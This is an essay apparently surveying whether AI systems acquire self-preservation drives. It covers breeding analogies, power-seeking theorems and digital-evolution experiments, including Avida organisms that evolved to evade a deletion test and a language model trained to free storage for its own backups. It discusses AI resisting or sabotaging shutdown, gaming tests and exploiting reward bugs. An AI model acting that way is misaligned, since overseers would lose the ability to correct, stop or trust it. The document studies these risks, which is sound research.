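Domesticated cattle kept their fear because they inherited it from wild ancestors and because it remained useful, since a calf that doesn't avoid danger may die before the farmer profits from it. A network that starts from random weights has no such inheritance. A pretrained language model has something closer to one, because it has learned to write as people who fear death would. Later training can make the model more obedient without removing that ability, much as breeding made cattle docile without removing their fear.

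### Who decides what gets copied

"Selection among AI systems" covers several processes, and they don't all resemble domestication equally well.

| What varies | What decides which variants continue | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A model's attempts during training | a score that developers choose | breeding, but with direct changes to the weights |
| Trained models in a laboratory | developers' tests and judgement | domestication |
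| Products on the market | customers, regulators and rival companies | breeding without a single breeder |
| Instructions that companies give their agents | costs and results, sometimes with little inspection | between breeding and natural selection |
| Programs that copy themselves without permission | their success at finding computers and avoiding deletion | natural selection in the wild |

Success depends directly on staying in operation only for the programs in the last row. A product can sell well without being able to prevent its own removal. But if a program spreads from computer to computer without permission, versions that are harder to delete will become more common. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral" and agree with Hendrycks that it would be dangerous. Such selection would also require something to change the weights, the instructions or the surrounding software from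 copy to copy.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection comes from an open environment. A release from the Hungarian research network HUN-REN says they advise people to keep complete, centralised control of AI reproduction. It also notes that AI systems could pass on improvements they acquired or designed, without waiting for lucky mutations, so they might evolve very quickly.

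People control most of this copying for now. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that people will at first decide which systems receive computing power, even once AI systems design their own successors. But dependence on people may not keep those systems helpful. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) points out that a line of AI systems could need resources from people to reproduce and still gain no advantage over its rivals by benefiting people. Selection favours helpfulness only if helpful systems get more of those resources.

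*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that people select AI for usefulness, which should make it submissive or sycophantic rather than domineering, and that nothing in the selection or the learning algorithms would produce a desire for control. The first claim is plausible, but the second is too strong. A useful agent finishes its work even when things go wrong, and selecting for that could also favour getting around people who try to stop it.

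An experiment shows how selecting for one trait can change another that nobody was selecting for. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up populations of 20 agents that answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. The agents all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. Each began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one, whose instructions they rewrote from those of one of the five most profitable agents.

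In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, and accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. In the other market, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token they wrote. An agent that wrote 310 tokens a round lost 210 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. Average length fell from 309 tokens to 160, and one surviving instruction began "You are a silent calculator". Accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent, although nobody had rewarded wrong answers. The model needs to write out its working to get such problems right, so selection for short answers also selected for wrong ones.

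The agents never learned the market's rules or received any feedback, so they could not have planned any of this. For comparison, Pilgrim and colleagues ran populations in which they removed two agents at random each round. Accuracy in those populations rose from 38 to 67 per cent, though the change was too uncertain to count as a real trend. Since accuracy did not fall, the rewriting alone is unlikely to have caused the collapse in the token market.

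The result weakens the comforting side of the domestication argument. Breeders who select for one trait also get any traits connected to it, just as selecting hares that bolt early could also lengthen their legs. If persistence at a task and resistance to interruption are connected in a language model, selecting for persistence will increase both. The experiment doesn't show whether they are connected, and its agents could avoid bankruptcy only through their answers.

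### What contraception shows

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use human evolution to argue that training an AI towards one result can leave it wanting something else, and that the difference may show only when the AI has new options. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, but it produced people who want sex, good food, company and status rather than as many copies of their genes as possible. Satisfying those wants used to go together with having children. When people found ways to have sex without having children, many of them used contraception.

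The example shows that a selection process can produce goals that differ from what it selects for, but by itself it doesn't show which goals will appear. Human wants include safety and food because these helped people's ancestors reproduce in almost every situation they faced. By analogy, a network should acquire tendencies towards whatever regularly helped it score well. It would acquire a tendency to stay in operation only if interruptions regularly reduced its reward.

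Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect training to copy human evolution closely. Their online supplement, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, stresses how little information a genome can hold. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. A whole brain had to be built from this, so natural selection strongly favoured simple solutions.

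Their example is friendship. Looking like a good friend helped our ancestors, and the simplest way to build a creature that looked like a good friend was to build one that was. But gradient descent directly adjusts billions of weights, which have room for a huge number of separate patterns. So a network can learn to sound friendly in each kind of conversation without becoming a friend, just as it can learn what drunk people say without getting drunk.

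The same reasoning applies to survival, though the conclusion is less alarming. A general fear of death is a simple solution for a small genome because it covers fire, predators and cliffs at once. A network with room for many patterns could learn to avoid each kind of failure in its training tasks without acquiring a general drive to survive. So if the supplement is right about friendship, we should also be less confident that training will produce an animal-like survival drive. Yudkowsky and Soares can still make the argument about coffee, that an AI with strange goals and the ability to plan would protect itself in order to achieve them.

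### Learning within a lifetime

The machine-learning researcher Quintin Pope had already criticised this use of evolution in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022). Natural selection could shape people's values only indirectly, through the genome, which sets up the brain's initial wiring, its ways of learning and the experiences it finds rewarding. A person's values then develop through learning. Gradient descent directly changes the network that ends up with the goals, so Pope thinks it is better compared to a person's learning within one lifetime.

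People who use contraception grew up in the modern world with brains that find sex rewarding but have no way to reward the spread of genes as such. They did not learn to want children on the savannah and then forget it in the city. None of their distant ancestors had the concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection could not simply have attached a desire to it. A language model, by contrast, can learn a detailed concept of what its developers want, though learning it does not guarantee that the model will act accordingly.

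Pope's comparison suggests looking for drives in the rewards a system actually receives. Babies do not have to learn that pain is bad, and pain makes them avoid many dangers before they understand death. A network has nothing like pain unless its training penalises damage or shutdown, so without such penalties it lacks one major source of human self-preservation. But people can also learn to value things that merely led to rewards, as when someone who starts saving money to buy things ends up wanting money for its own sake. A network might likewise come to value staying in operation if this repeatedly helped it get reward.

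We can't judge from humans how likely learning alone is to produce self-preservation. People learn to protect their lives, but they also have evolved fears, and no one can raise a child without those fears to see how much learning would produce by itself.

Selective breeding is another alternative to Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison. Breeders choose the conditions in which animals live and the traits that let them breed, much as developers choose a model's texts, tasks and rewards. Dogs are therefore a more relevant example than wild animals. They don't serve people perfectly, but many breeds rarely attack people, which is roughly what their breeders wanted. Developers can also penalise an unwanted behaviour directly, whereas breeders have to wait for an animal that happens to lack it. However, developers can do this only if the behaviour appears during training and they recognise it.

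On this comparison, the drives that appear will depend heavily on what people find useful, and a limited form of self-preservation is often useful. Boudry, writing for Human Progress, rejects Isaac Asimov's fictional Third Law of Robotics, which requires a robot to protect its own existence, and wants AI systems to be indifferent when authorised people shut them down. But a company that pays for a week-long computing job will want its agent to restart after a crash, save its work and keep enough memory free to continue. Training on such jobs rewards the agent for continuing to run. If the agent generalises too broadly from this training, it may try to recover from an authorised shutdown as it would from a crash.

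## Theorems and arguments about goals that serve almost any purpose

An agent that treats an authorised shutdown like a crash has carried over a habit from training. Russell's coffee robot instead protects itself because it can't fetch the coffee once someone has switched it off. Omohundro and Bostrom had already argued that survival is useful for almost any goal, and that some other things are too. Since 2015, researchers have tried to turn their argument into theorems. They have proved that, in certain simple worlds, most goals favour staying in operation. It is much less clear that the goals a network gets from training resemble a random sample of possible goals.

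### Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists

Omohundro starts by arguing that a system with a goal will do better if it understands how it works and improves itself. A system that improves itself then has a reason to state its goals exactly, as a utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a number). Chin sums up the resulting drives as four: becoming more efficient, protecting the goal from change, gathering resources and avoiding shutdown. Nobody has to program these in, because they follow from pursuing a goal rationally.

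Bostrom lists five instrumental goals and gives exceptions to them.

| Instrumental goal | Why it helps | When it may not help |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | an agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal | the goal does not extend into the future |
| Keeping the same final goals | a future self with other goals would work towards those instead | others will trust the agent only if it visibly changes its goals |
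| Better reasoning and knowledge | the agent makes better decisions | the agent has reliable advisers, or learning costs more than it gains |
| Better technology | the same materials yield more of what the agent values | development costs too much |
| Resources | matter and energy are useful for almost any project | resources are expensive to get, or rivals already hold them |

Intelligence can stop being useful. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its brain.

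However, a modest goal does not guarantee modest behaviour. Suppose an agent wants only to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to count them again and again. Each count adds less certainty than the last, but the agent will continue as long as counting has no downside and no other action serves its goal better. This weakens LeCun's claim that a coffee robot would lose its reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee, since the robot might also want to make sure that the coffee had arrived.

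Bostrom combines the list with the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. If so, we can't assume that a very intelligent machine will have humane goals, but the list may still help us predict some of its instrumental goals. Bostrom says these are useful for "a wide range" of final goals, but doesn't say how wide.

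### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, found a way to count the goals that favor a given action. They use a standard model, the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, actions that move an agent between them, and a reward for each state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward. Researchers usually fix the rewards and look for the best policy, but Turner and colleagues fix only the environment and ask how many possible assignments of rewards to states would make a given action best.

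Suppose an agent can either enter a shutdown state or go to a hub, from which it can enter any of three other end states. Once it enters an end state, it stays there forever. If the agent maximises its average reward over unlimited time, only the reward of the end state matters.

If the rewards of the four end states are drawn independently from one continuous distribution, ties have probability zero and each end state has a 1/4 chance of having the highest reward. The best policy enters shutdown if shutdown has the highest reward and otherwise goes to the hub, so it goes to the hub with probability 3/4. With 99 end states beyond the hub, the probability would be 99/100.

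This calculation gives survival no special value. Shutdown is as likely as any other end state to have a high reward, but the hub leads to three end states.

The argument also works without a random draw. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 3 and 0, can be assigned to the end states in 24 ways. Six of these give the 10 to shutdown and 18 give it to a state beyond the hub, so the fraction favouring the hub is again 3/4. The theorems of Turner and colleagues generalise this. Roughly, if one branch contains a copy of everything the other offers, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the larger branch as favour the smaller one.

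They define the power of a state as, roughly, how well an agent could do from there on average across many possible rewards. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent in shutdown gets an average reward of 1/2. An agent at the hub can choose the best of three end states, so it gets an average reward of 3/4. Going to the hub therefore counts as seeking power, although it involves no influence over anyone.

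More power is not always the better choice. Suppose one road leads, after a delay, to any of three end states, while a short cut leads to only two of them. The long road gives the agent more power because it leaves all three open. But with probability 2/3, the highest reward is at one of the two end states the short cut reaches, and then the short cut is better. Turner and colleagues use a case like this to show that their result is not true by definition.

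The result also depends on how much the agent cares about the future. An agent that cared only about its next state would compare the hub's own reward with the reward for shutdown. If those rewards came from the same distribution, the agent would choose each option half the time.

In Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost is stuck in a "game over" state, while a player who avoids it can still reach thousands of other lasting situations. Turner and colleagues prove that most reward functions, hardly any of which resemble the game's real score, therefore make it best in the long run to avoid the ghost.

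### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers optimal policies over a range of rewards, in environments with finitely many states that the agent can fully observe. It does not describe what training finds. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal and that most real tasks hide some information from the agent. They also note that developers usually try to choose a good reward, so the number of rewards that favour each action is not our only evidence about how an agent will act.

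The result depends on which end states one counts. Suppose the agent in the example could tidy the room in five different ways before switching itself off, and its reward could depend on how it left the room. It would then have five end states in which it is off and three in which it is on, so the hub would be best with probability only 3/8. Most goals favor survival when being switched off leaves few differences that those goals could be about.

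In later work, Turner pointed out that reward changes a network during training but doesn't ensure that the network will pursue reward in new situations. So even if most rewards made it optimal to avoid shutdown, a network trained on one of them might have learned only a set of habits that happened to score well.

### Agents that are not optimal

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the requirement that the agent act optimally. They consider any procedure whose choice depends on some adjustable setting, such as a reward function. Suppose one can rearrange each setting that leads to outcome A in n ways that lead to outcome B instead, without ever producing the same new setting twice. Then at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A. They call such a procedure retargetable.

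Suppose Pac-Man can end up with a ghost, a cherry or an apple, worth 10, 5 and 0 respectively. Swapping the ghost's value with the cherry's makes the cherry best, and swapping it instead with the apple's makes the apple best. The ghost is best in two of the six ways to assign the three values, and a piece of fruit is best in the other four.

The theorem covers some very simple programs. One takes a setting from 1 to 6 and walks into the ghost only if the setting is 1, so it survives on five of its six settings. Another ignores its setting and picks one of the three outcomes at random, so it survives two times in three. This breadth is a mathematical strength, but it makes satisfying the theorem poor evidence of a drive. The random program, for example, would do nothing to protect itself if someone added a second ghost.

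What the setting controls also matters. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player can move in four directions or jump. Suppose the player will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If the setting attaches rewards to the five first moves, four-fifths of the arrangements favour some other move, and the player dies. If it attaches rewards to the situations the player could eventually reach, most arrangements favour the ladder. The tendency to survive appears only when the program chooses moves based on where they lead. A network that has learned a separate habit for each situation may be closer to the program that rewards first moves.

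Turner and Tadepalli use the same game to argue that better training methods will make the tendency stronger. DQN, the Atari-playing program, never learned to leave the first room, so changing the reward could not make it go to another. A program that can explore three more rooms might find a sword there. If the key in the first room is worth more than the sword, the program stays and takes the key, and if someone swaps the values, it leaves to get the sword.

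They therefore speculate that, for most rewards, sufficiently capable methods will train agents that seek power in the real world. Today's language models are easy to redirect, since a user can give them a new task in a sentence. But users' instructions and developers' rewards are not a random sample of the possible ones, and the theorem is only about how many of those lead to power-seeking.

### Goals that training does not settle

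Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, add training to the model. They define the training-compatible goals as all those for which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so an agent that learned to reach the coin would behave just like one that learned to reach the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the trained agent ignored it and ran to the end.

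Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on. None of the states it can reach from there appeared in training, so rearranging their rewards does not change how well a goal fits the training data. The proof again uses swaps. If a training-compatible goal favours shutdown, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can keep returning to produces another training-compatible goal that favours carrying on. If there are n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. This lower bound is 75 per cent for three states and 99 per cent for 99.

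Shutdown is less attractive in this model than in the example with the hub, because the agent receives the shutdown reward only once. Suppose the discount is 0.9, so that each step's reward is worth 90 per cent as much as the previous step's. An agent that can move straight to a state with a reward of 2 at every step, and stay there, can expect a discounted total of 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20. Shutdown would be better only if its single reward were more than 20. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative. If the agent lost a point at every step it kept running, it would have a reason to shut down.

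Their most important assumptions are that the agent learns a goal at all, and that this goal is a random draw from those compatible with training. The CoinRun result supports the idea that training can leave a goal unsettled. But the agent there generalised in an understandable way, by going to where the coin had always been, rather than acting as if it had assigned random rewards to unfamiliar states. Likewise, if developers reward a model for accepting shutdown in a thousand training tasks, it may well accept shutdown in a new one, even though a random draw would treat the new shutdown as unrelated to the others. Their result therefore shows that training data can leave a goal undetermined in new situations, but it doesn't predict how a real network will generalise to them.

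### Being useful and being pursued

Bostrom infers that if something would help with many goals, many agents will probably pursue it. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that this does not follow. Thorstad would find money useful, but would not rob a bank even if certain of getting away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent with several goals may give up something very useful for one goal because getting it would harm the others. To show that AI could permanently disempower humanity, one would have to show that agents will pursue power so strongly that almost nothing else matters to them.

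Thorstad also argues that the theorems treat an agent as both very wise and very foolish. The agent is supposed to be clever enough to overcome human opposition, yet the models represent it with simple reinforcement learning and leave out any understanding of why it should not do so. Existing systems can already reproduce many human moral judgements. This only partly answers the worry because, as Thorstad acknowledges, a system can know what people consider wrong without acting on that knowledge.

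A related criticism applies to a 2015 theorem about resources by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. The theorem describes a universe divided into regions and an agent that decides how to spread resources among them. If the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, it will prefer to strip that region when it can use the resources better elsewhere. Thorstad considers this a familiar point about trade-offs. The danger comes from assuming that the agent places no value on a region where people live, so the theorem does little to show that agents will be indifferent in this way.

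Thorstad mainly argues against the prediction of catastrophe, and the argument is weaker against the narrower claim about staying in operation. Thorstad accepts that some of the theorems support the claim that agents will keep their options open and avoid shutdown, though not that they will seek power. But the bank example applies to shutdown too. A model may have a reason to keep running because its task is unfinished, and a stronger reason not to interfere with the people in charge of it.

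Gallow's result is similarly mixed. Gallow assumes that an agent's basic desires are random and finds that rationality still biases the agent towards three things: leaving less up to chance, keeping the same desires and, as Thorstad reports, keeping options open. Tarsney (2025) reports in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that Gallow does not think power-seeking belongs on the list. Everyone would have a reason to want power if it were defined as the ability to get what one wants without giving anything up, but Gallow finds that claim uninteresting because it follows from the definition alone.

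A similar complaint applies to Bostrom's wording. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, by Nate Sharadin, argues that the thesis needs an account of what "promoting" a goal means, and that existing accounts probably cannot support its more alarming conclusions. The theorems avoid this problem by replacing "promote" with a precise quantity, such as expected reward, but they apply only to agents that maximise that quantity.

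### Whether a rational agent has to keep its goals

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, by Southan, Ward and Semler, rejects one item on Bostrom's list, the preservation of final goals. It mainly argues that giving up a goal is not in itself a failure to take the means to a goal the agent has. Suppose a technician offers to change a machine's goal from making paperclips to making staples. If the machine agrees, it will make no more paperclips, but by then it will no longer have the goal of making them.

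A defender of Bostrom can reply that the machine decides while paperclips are still its goal, and that refusing the offer serves that goal because it would lead to more paperclips. The disagreement is about whether rationality requires an agent to judge its future by its present goals.

We may not need to settle this to predict what a machine will do. A program that scores every plan by the number of paperclips it leads to will give a low score to letting people change that goal, whatever philosophers conclude about rationality. A program that considers only the means to its current task, without modelling its own future goals, may have no reason to resist the change. The timing problem also concerns only changes to an agent's goals. An agent that lets people change its goals can still have a reason to avoid being switched off before it finishes its present task.

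### A partial defence

Tarsney thinks the thesis contains an important truth. Tarsney's model uses decision trees, in which an agent moves through choices and chance events until it reaches an outcome. A plan for the whole tree gives each outcome a probability, and Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery. An agent's power is the range of lotteries it can bring about.

Tarsney represents ignorance about final goals by imagining an agent whose preferences are drawn at random, without favouring any outcome over another. If one choice keeps open every lottery that another does, and at least one more, the agent is more likely to take the first choice than the second. If the first choice widens the range of available lotteries in every direction, the agent is practically certain to take it, and will even give something up or accept some risk to do so.

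Survival seems to fit this pattern. A destroyed agent can no longer affect anything, so only one lottery remains. If the agent survives, it could get the same lottery by doing nothing, and it could also do other things. Tarsney makes a similar argument for free information, which an agent can always ignore.

Tarsney admits that the argument about survival idealises a little, and the idealisation matters. If a model disables a shutdown script and then does nothing, the result is not the same as if it had obeyed, because its developers have lost control of it and may stop trusting it. If the model values following the developers' instructions, complying with the shutdown offers something that surviving by sabotage cannot. Tarsney acknowledges that in nearly all real choices, each option closes off something that another leaves open.

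For such choices there may be no answer to the question of which option gives more power. Tarsney proves this with an example, given here with four outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving a chance of 1/3 for each of the others. The other option lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that is happy with three outcomes and dislikes the fourth gets an expected value of 1 from the first option and 5/6 from the second. An agent that wants one outcome and is indifferent among the rest gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. We can't say which option an agent will probably choose without knowing something about its goals.

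The exception is an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would find that attractive unless they had to give up a great deal to get it or their prospects were already excellent. In a world with many strong rivals, where seizing power is risky and rules out things like a quiet life, the thesis may be of little use for predicting what an agent will do.

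Tarsney also considers agents that dislike power-seeking itself. If we know nothing about an agent, it is no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it, so on balance it may still tend to seek power. But developers do know something about the agents they train, and can try to give them an aversion to resisting shutdown. Tarsney doesn't argue that they will fail or that the goals of real AI systems will resemble random ones.

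### Where the goals come from

None of these arguments involves ancestors, offspring or competition for survival. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, makes this point in reply to the objection that humans seek power only because they evolved. Its argument rests on the usefulness of power, not on a comparison with humans. Carlsmith thinks a better version of the objection is that developers can try to train systems not to seek power, whereas human evolution involved no such effort.

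However, the arguments assume that the system pursues goals. *Against Instrumental Convergence*, a forum post, objects that most possible minds are not maximisers of utility in the usual sense. One can describe any behaviour as maximising something. For example, a machine that grabs whatever trash it sees maximises a utility function that gives 1 to grabbing visible trash and 0 to everything else. That description gives no reason to expect the machine to protect itself, because the machine doesn't choose its actions by predicting their consequences.

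Grace (2021) describes several ways an argument about rational agents could apply to a real machine. In one, the system has an incentive to reform its own inconsistent preferences, which requires it to care about the results already. In another, the incentive acts on whatever produces the system, such as explicit design or a procedure that selects for success. Gradient descent is such a procedure, so training may favour planning if planning towards an outcome scores better than a collection of habits and the network can learn to plan.

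*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) suggests how training could strengthen the wrong goals. If a system has far-reaching goals of its own and expects its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour, it would behave well during training and earn a high reward. The reward would reinforce those goals, because they led it to behave well. The system must already have such goals and understand its situation before this reinforcement can begin.

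The delivery robots described earlier differ in this respect. Instrumental convergence predicts the planning robot's behaviour well because that robot compares the results of its options. The theorems give no reason to expect the robot that learned from recordings to find ways of staying on that were not in those recordings. The theorems do not require an evolutionary history, but they apply to a trained network only if training has produced something that works like the planning robot, with a goal it pursues from one situation to the next.

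## Experiments with evolved programs and small trained agents

Researchers can look for drives in systems small enough to analyze in detail. In some of these systems, a program lasts only by copying itself, so selection is only for survival. In others, researchers choose a score and strengthen whatever raises it. This distinction differs from the one between evolution and gradient descent, because researchers can evolve programs for a score and can also train a network on a stand-in for survival.

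### Programs that compete for memory

The biologist Thomas Ray built a simulated computer called Tierra and put a single program into it. The program was 80 instructions long, and all it could do was copy itself. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, gives the rules of this world:

- The memory holds about 60,000 instructions, and programs take short turns on the processor.
- Copying sometimes goes wrong, so offspring can differ from their parents.
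- When programs fill 80 per cent of the memory, a routine called the reaper starts deleting them. Older programs usually go first, and programs that cause errors go sooner.
- A program cannot overwrite another program's memory, but it can read and run the instructions there.

A program in Tierra becomes common if it leaves copies faster than the reaper removes them. Nothing scores the programs. Grimmer therefore counts Tierra and a later system, Avida, as real evolution inside a computer, not just a model of it.

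Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) report in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that Ray's first run that did not crash produced a complex ecology, including parasites. Ray had thought it might take years of adjustment before anything interesting happened.

One kind of parasite can arise from a single mutation. The original program marks its parts with short patterns and finds its own length by searching for the pattern at its end. A mutation can turn the pattern in front of the copying routine into a second end marker. The mutant then measures itself as 45 instructions long and produces offspring that lack the copying routine. These offspring can't reproduce on their own, but their search for the missing routine continues into neighbouring memory, where they can find and run the routine of an intact program. The parasite has only 45 instructions to copy, so it multiplies faster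 than its host when the rules favour small programs. If hosts become scarce, the searches fail, the parasites accumulate errors and the reaper removes them.

Programs that resisted these parasites then evolved, followed by a 51-instruction parasite that got past the resistance. Ray also found "hyper-parasites". When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine never returns control. It replaces the parasite's record of its own location and size with the hyper-parasite's, so from then on the parasite's processor time goes into copying the hyper-parasite.

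Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes a program that obtained extra processor time, found at the end of a run of 15 billion instructions. It was 36 instructions long but reserved 72 places in memory for each of its offspring. In that run, the length of a program's turn on the processor depended on how much memory it occupied, so the unused space doubled its processor time. Nothing in the program refers to processor time. It contains an instruction that doubles a number at the right moment, and programs with that instruction left more copies.

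On the selected-effects theory, the doubling is for getting processor time, but it is still hard to call it a drive. If Ray had made every turn the same length, the program would have kept reserving 72 places and gained nothing. A drive to gather resources would lead to more than one way of getting them. Copying is the one tendency in Tierra that persists across different neighbours and conditions, and Ray wrote that into the first program.

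Selection in Tierra also did little to improve the survival of individual programs. Early in a run, most programs copied themselves once before the reaper deleted them. Over time they evolved mainly to copy themselves faster. The first program needed 839 steps to make its first copy, while the smallest descendant, with 22 instructions, needed 146. A program that lasted a long time without copying itself would have left no descendants.

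### Organisms that stopped copying during a test

In Avida, self-copying programs, which researchers call organisms, earn extra processor time by carrying out calculations. To study how organisms cope with high mutation rates, Charles Ofria tried to prevent them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. The system deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent.

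According to Lehman and colleagues, copying rates stayed level at first and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs and to copy quickly otherwise.

Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. Copying rates still rose, because organisms evolved to do the calculations that sped up copying only some of the time. An organism that did them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of looking slow during the test, and its descendants could be fast afterwards. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the normal environment and deleting any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

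In Sober's terms, there was selection for looking slow in the test, not for being slow. Avoiding deletion is clearly the selected effect of the response to the test inputs, so this response is the nearest thing to self-protection in these evolved programs. But each organism had only a fixed response to particular inputs, which stopped working as soon as Ofria changed them. Evasion continued through his first repair because the population kept producing new variants, some of which happened to pass. No organism had a general tendency to avoid deletion, and none needed to represent that it was being tested.

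### Self-copying without an ancestor

Ray's first program and the organisms that start a typical Avida experiment could already copy themselves. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues tested whether self-copying would appear without anyone programming it in. They filled a computer's memory with 131,072 programs, each a random string of 64 characters, in a language with ten instructions. In every round, called an epoch, the system joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as one program for a limited number of steps, and separated the halves again. The instructions could rewrite the program containing them, so either half could change. The system did not score programs, and it never added or removed any.

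Self-copying programs took over within 16,000 epochs in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues. They detected this by measuring how well the text compressed, since many copies of the same text compress well and random text does not. One of these programs used a loop to copy itself onto the neighbouring program one character at a time. It wrote the copy backwards, but the copy still worked because the instructions read the same in both directions.

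Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that the copiers came mainly from programs rewriting themselves and one another. Runs without random mutation produced takeovers about as often as runs with it. When the researchers stopped runs after 128 epochs, enough time for a copier present at the start to spread, only 3 in 1,000 showed a takeover.

Part of that conclusion has not held up. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), from the same Google team, built a detector in a follow-up paper, *BFF*. The detector recognises a self-copier as soon as it appears, even if the self-copier later dies out. It pairs a program with random text, pairs the resulting copy with fresh random text, and repeats this five times in several parallel chains. A program passes if enough of its 64 characters end up in the right places.

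With this detector, they counted how many programs they had to test before finding the first copier:

| Source of the programs | Programs tested, on average |
|---|---|
| Interacting pairs, as in the 2024 experiment | 5,000,000 |
| Uniformly random characters | 29,000,000 |
| Random characters, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one helpful extra character in the mix | 94,000 |

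Copiers therefore appear sooner by chance alone than through interaction, if the random characters include enough instructions. But a copier can spread only if programs interact. Knierim and colleagues also prevented the system from joining copied fragments into more complicated ones. Copiers still appeared, but they no longer took over.

Self-copying programs do not arise in every such world. In a language with only one instruction, the shortest self-copier that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write took up 60 of the 64 characters, and none appeared in billions of executions. None appeared in a variant that allowed a 25-character copier either. When the researchers planted a copier in either version, it often took over.

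A working self-copier turns whatever program it meets into a copy of itself. This standing tendency towards one kind of outcome across many situations counts as a very simple drive under the definition used here. It is not a drive for self-preservation, because when a copier lands in the second half of a pair, it does nothing to stop the other program from running first and possibly destroying it. When the researchers planted a single copier among random programs, copiers took over within 128 epochs only 22 per cent of the time.

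Some programs did evolve a sort of protection. In another experiment, programs in a different language shared one long strip of memory, and the processor started at random points on it. Starting in the middle of a program that copied itself usually caused an error. Many of the copiers that evolved had a long stretch of useless instructions followed by a short working part, which made a bad starting point less likely. This padding also slowed copying, so its length was a compromise between protection and speed. It protected the copier without any behaviour directed at a threat.

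### A language model trained on freed storage

The evolved programs are tiny, and none of them learns during its lifetime. In *Survival is the Only Reward*, Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) tried to apply selection for survival to a language model. They began with three copies of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion weights, and gave each one access to a simulated network of Linux computers. The model explored the network, listed ways to free up storage space, and wrote and ran code to do so. If the code failed, the model got three attempts to fix it. The researchers kept only the records of runs that gained space, and after about every 4,500 records they fine-tuned the model on what they had kept.

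The copy that trained on all the records it had gathered went from freeing about 3 per cent of the available space to about 17 per cent after twelve rounds of training. A second copy, which trained on its three most recent sets of records, went from about 3 to 9 per cent. A third, which trained on its three most successful sets, went from 4 to almost 12 per cent and then fell back to 6. The first copy's skill carried over to Windows computers, where it freed about 16 per cent of the space, compared with under 4 per cent for the original model.

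Dodgson and colleagues describe storage as the resource that keeps the agent in existence, because the agent could use it to back itself up. The number of megabytes freed determined which records went into training, so it served as a score, although they say their method has no reward or objective function. Selection acted on records of behaviour rather than on models. A model that freed nothing was not deleted, but the record of that run could not go into the next training set.

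The model's instructions also stated that its overall goal was to find and free up space for future backups, so it did not have to learn that storage was worth having. Training made it much better at this task, but we would need to remove the instruction to find out whether it had also acquired a drive. If it kept clearing space when someone asked it to write a letter, that would be good evidence of a drive.

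One unintended result was that, as training went on, the models' code worked more often after corrections but almost never on the first attempt. In the first copy, first-attempt success during data collection rose to 55 per cent, then dropped to zero at the sixth version and stayed there. Dodgson and colleagues think the models learned to explore by writing code that would fail with informative error messages.

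A simpler explanation is that failing first may have spread because it left more copies of itself in the training data, much like a gene, whether or not it helped to free any space. Every record from a successful run went into training, and a run with a corrected error produced at least four records, while a run with no errors produced three. Keeping only one record from each run would separate the two explanations.

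### Evolving for a score

People can also evolve programs for a score, in which case survival matters only as far as it affects the score. Lehman and colleagues describe a neural network that a team at the University of Freiburg evolved to play the Atari game Q\*bert. The network lured an enemy into jumping off the platform along with the player's character. The game awarded points for the enemy's death but, because of a bug, did not deduct a life for the character's death. The network repeated this until the game reached its time limit.

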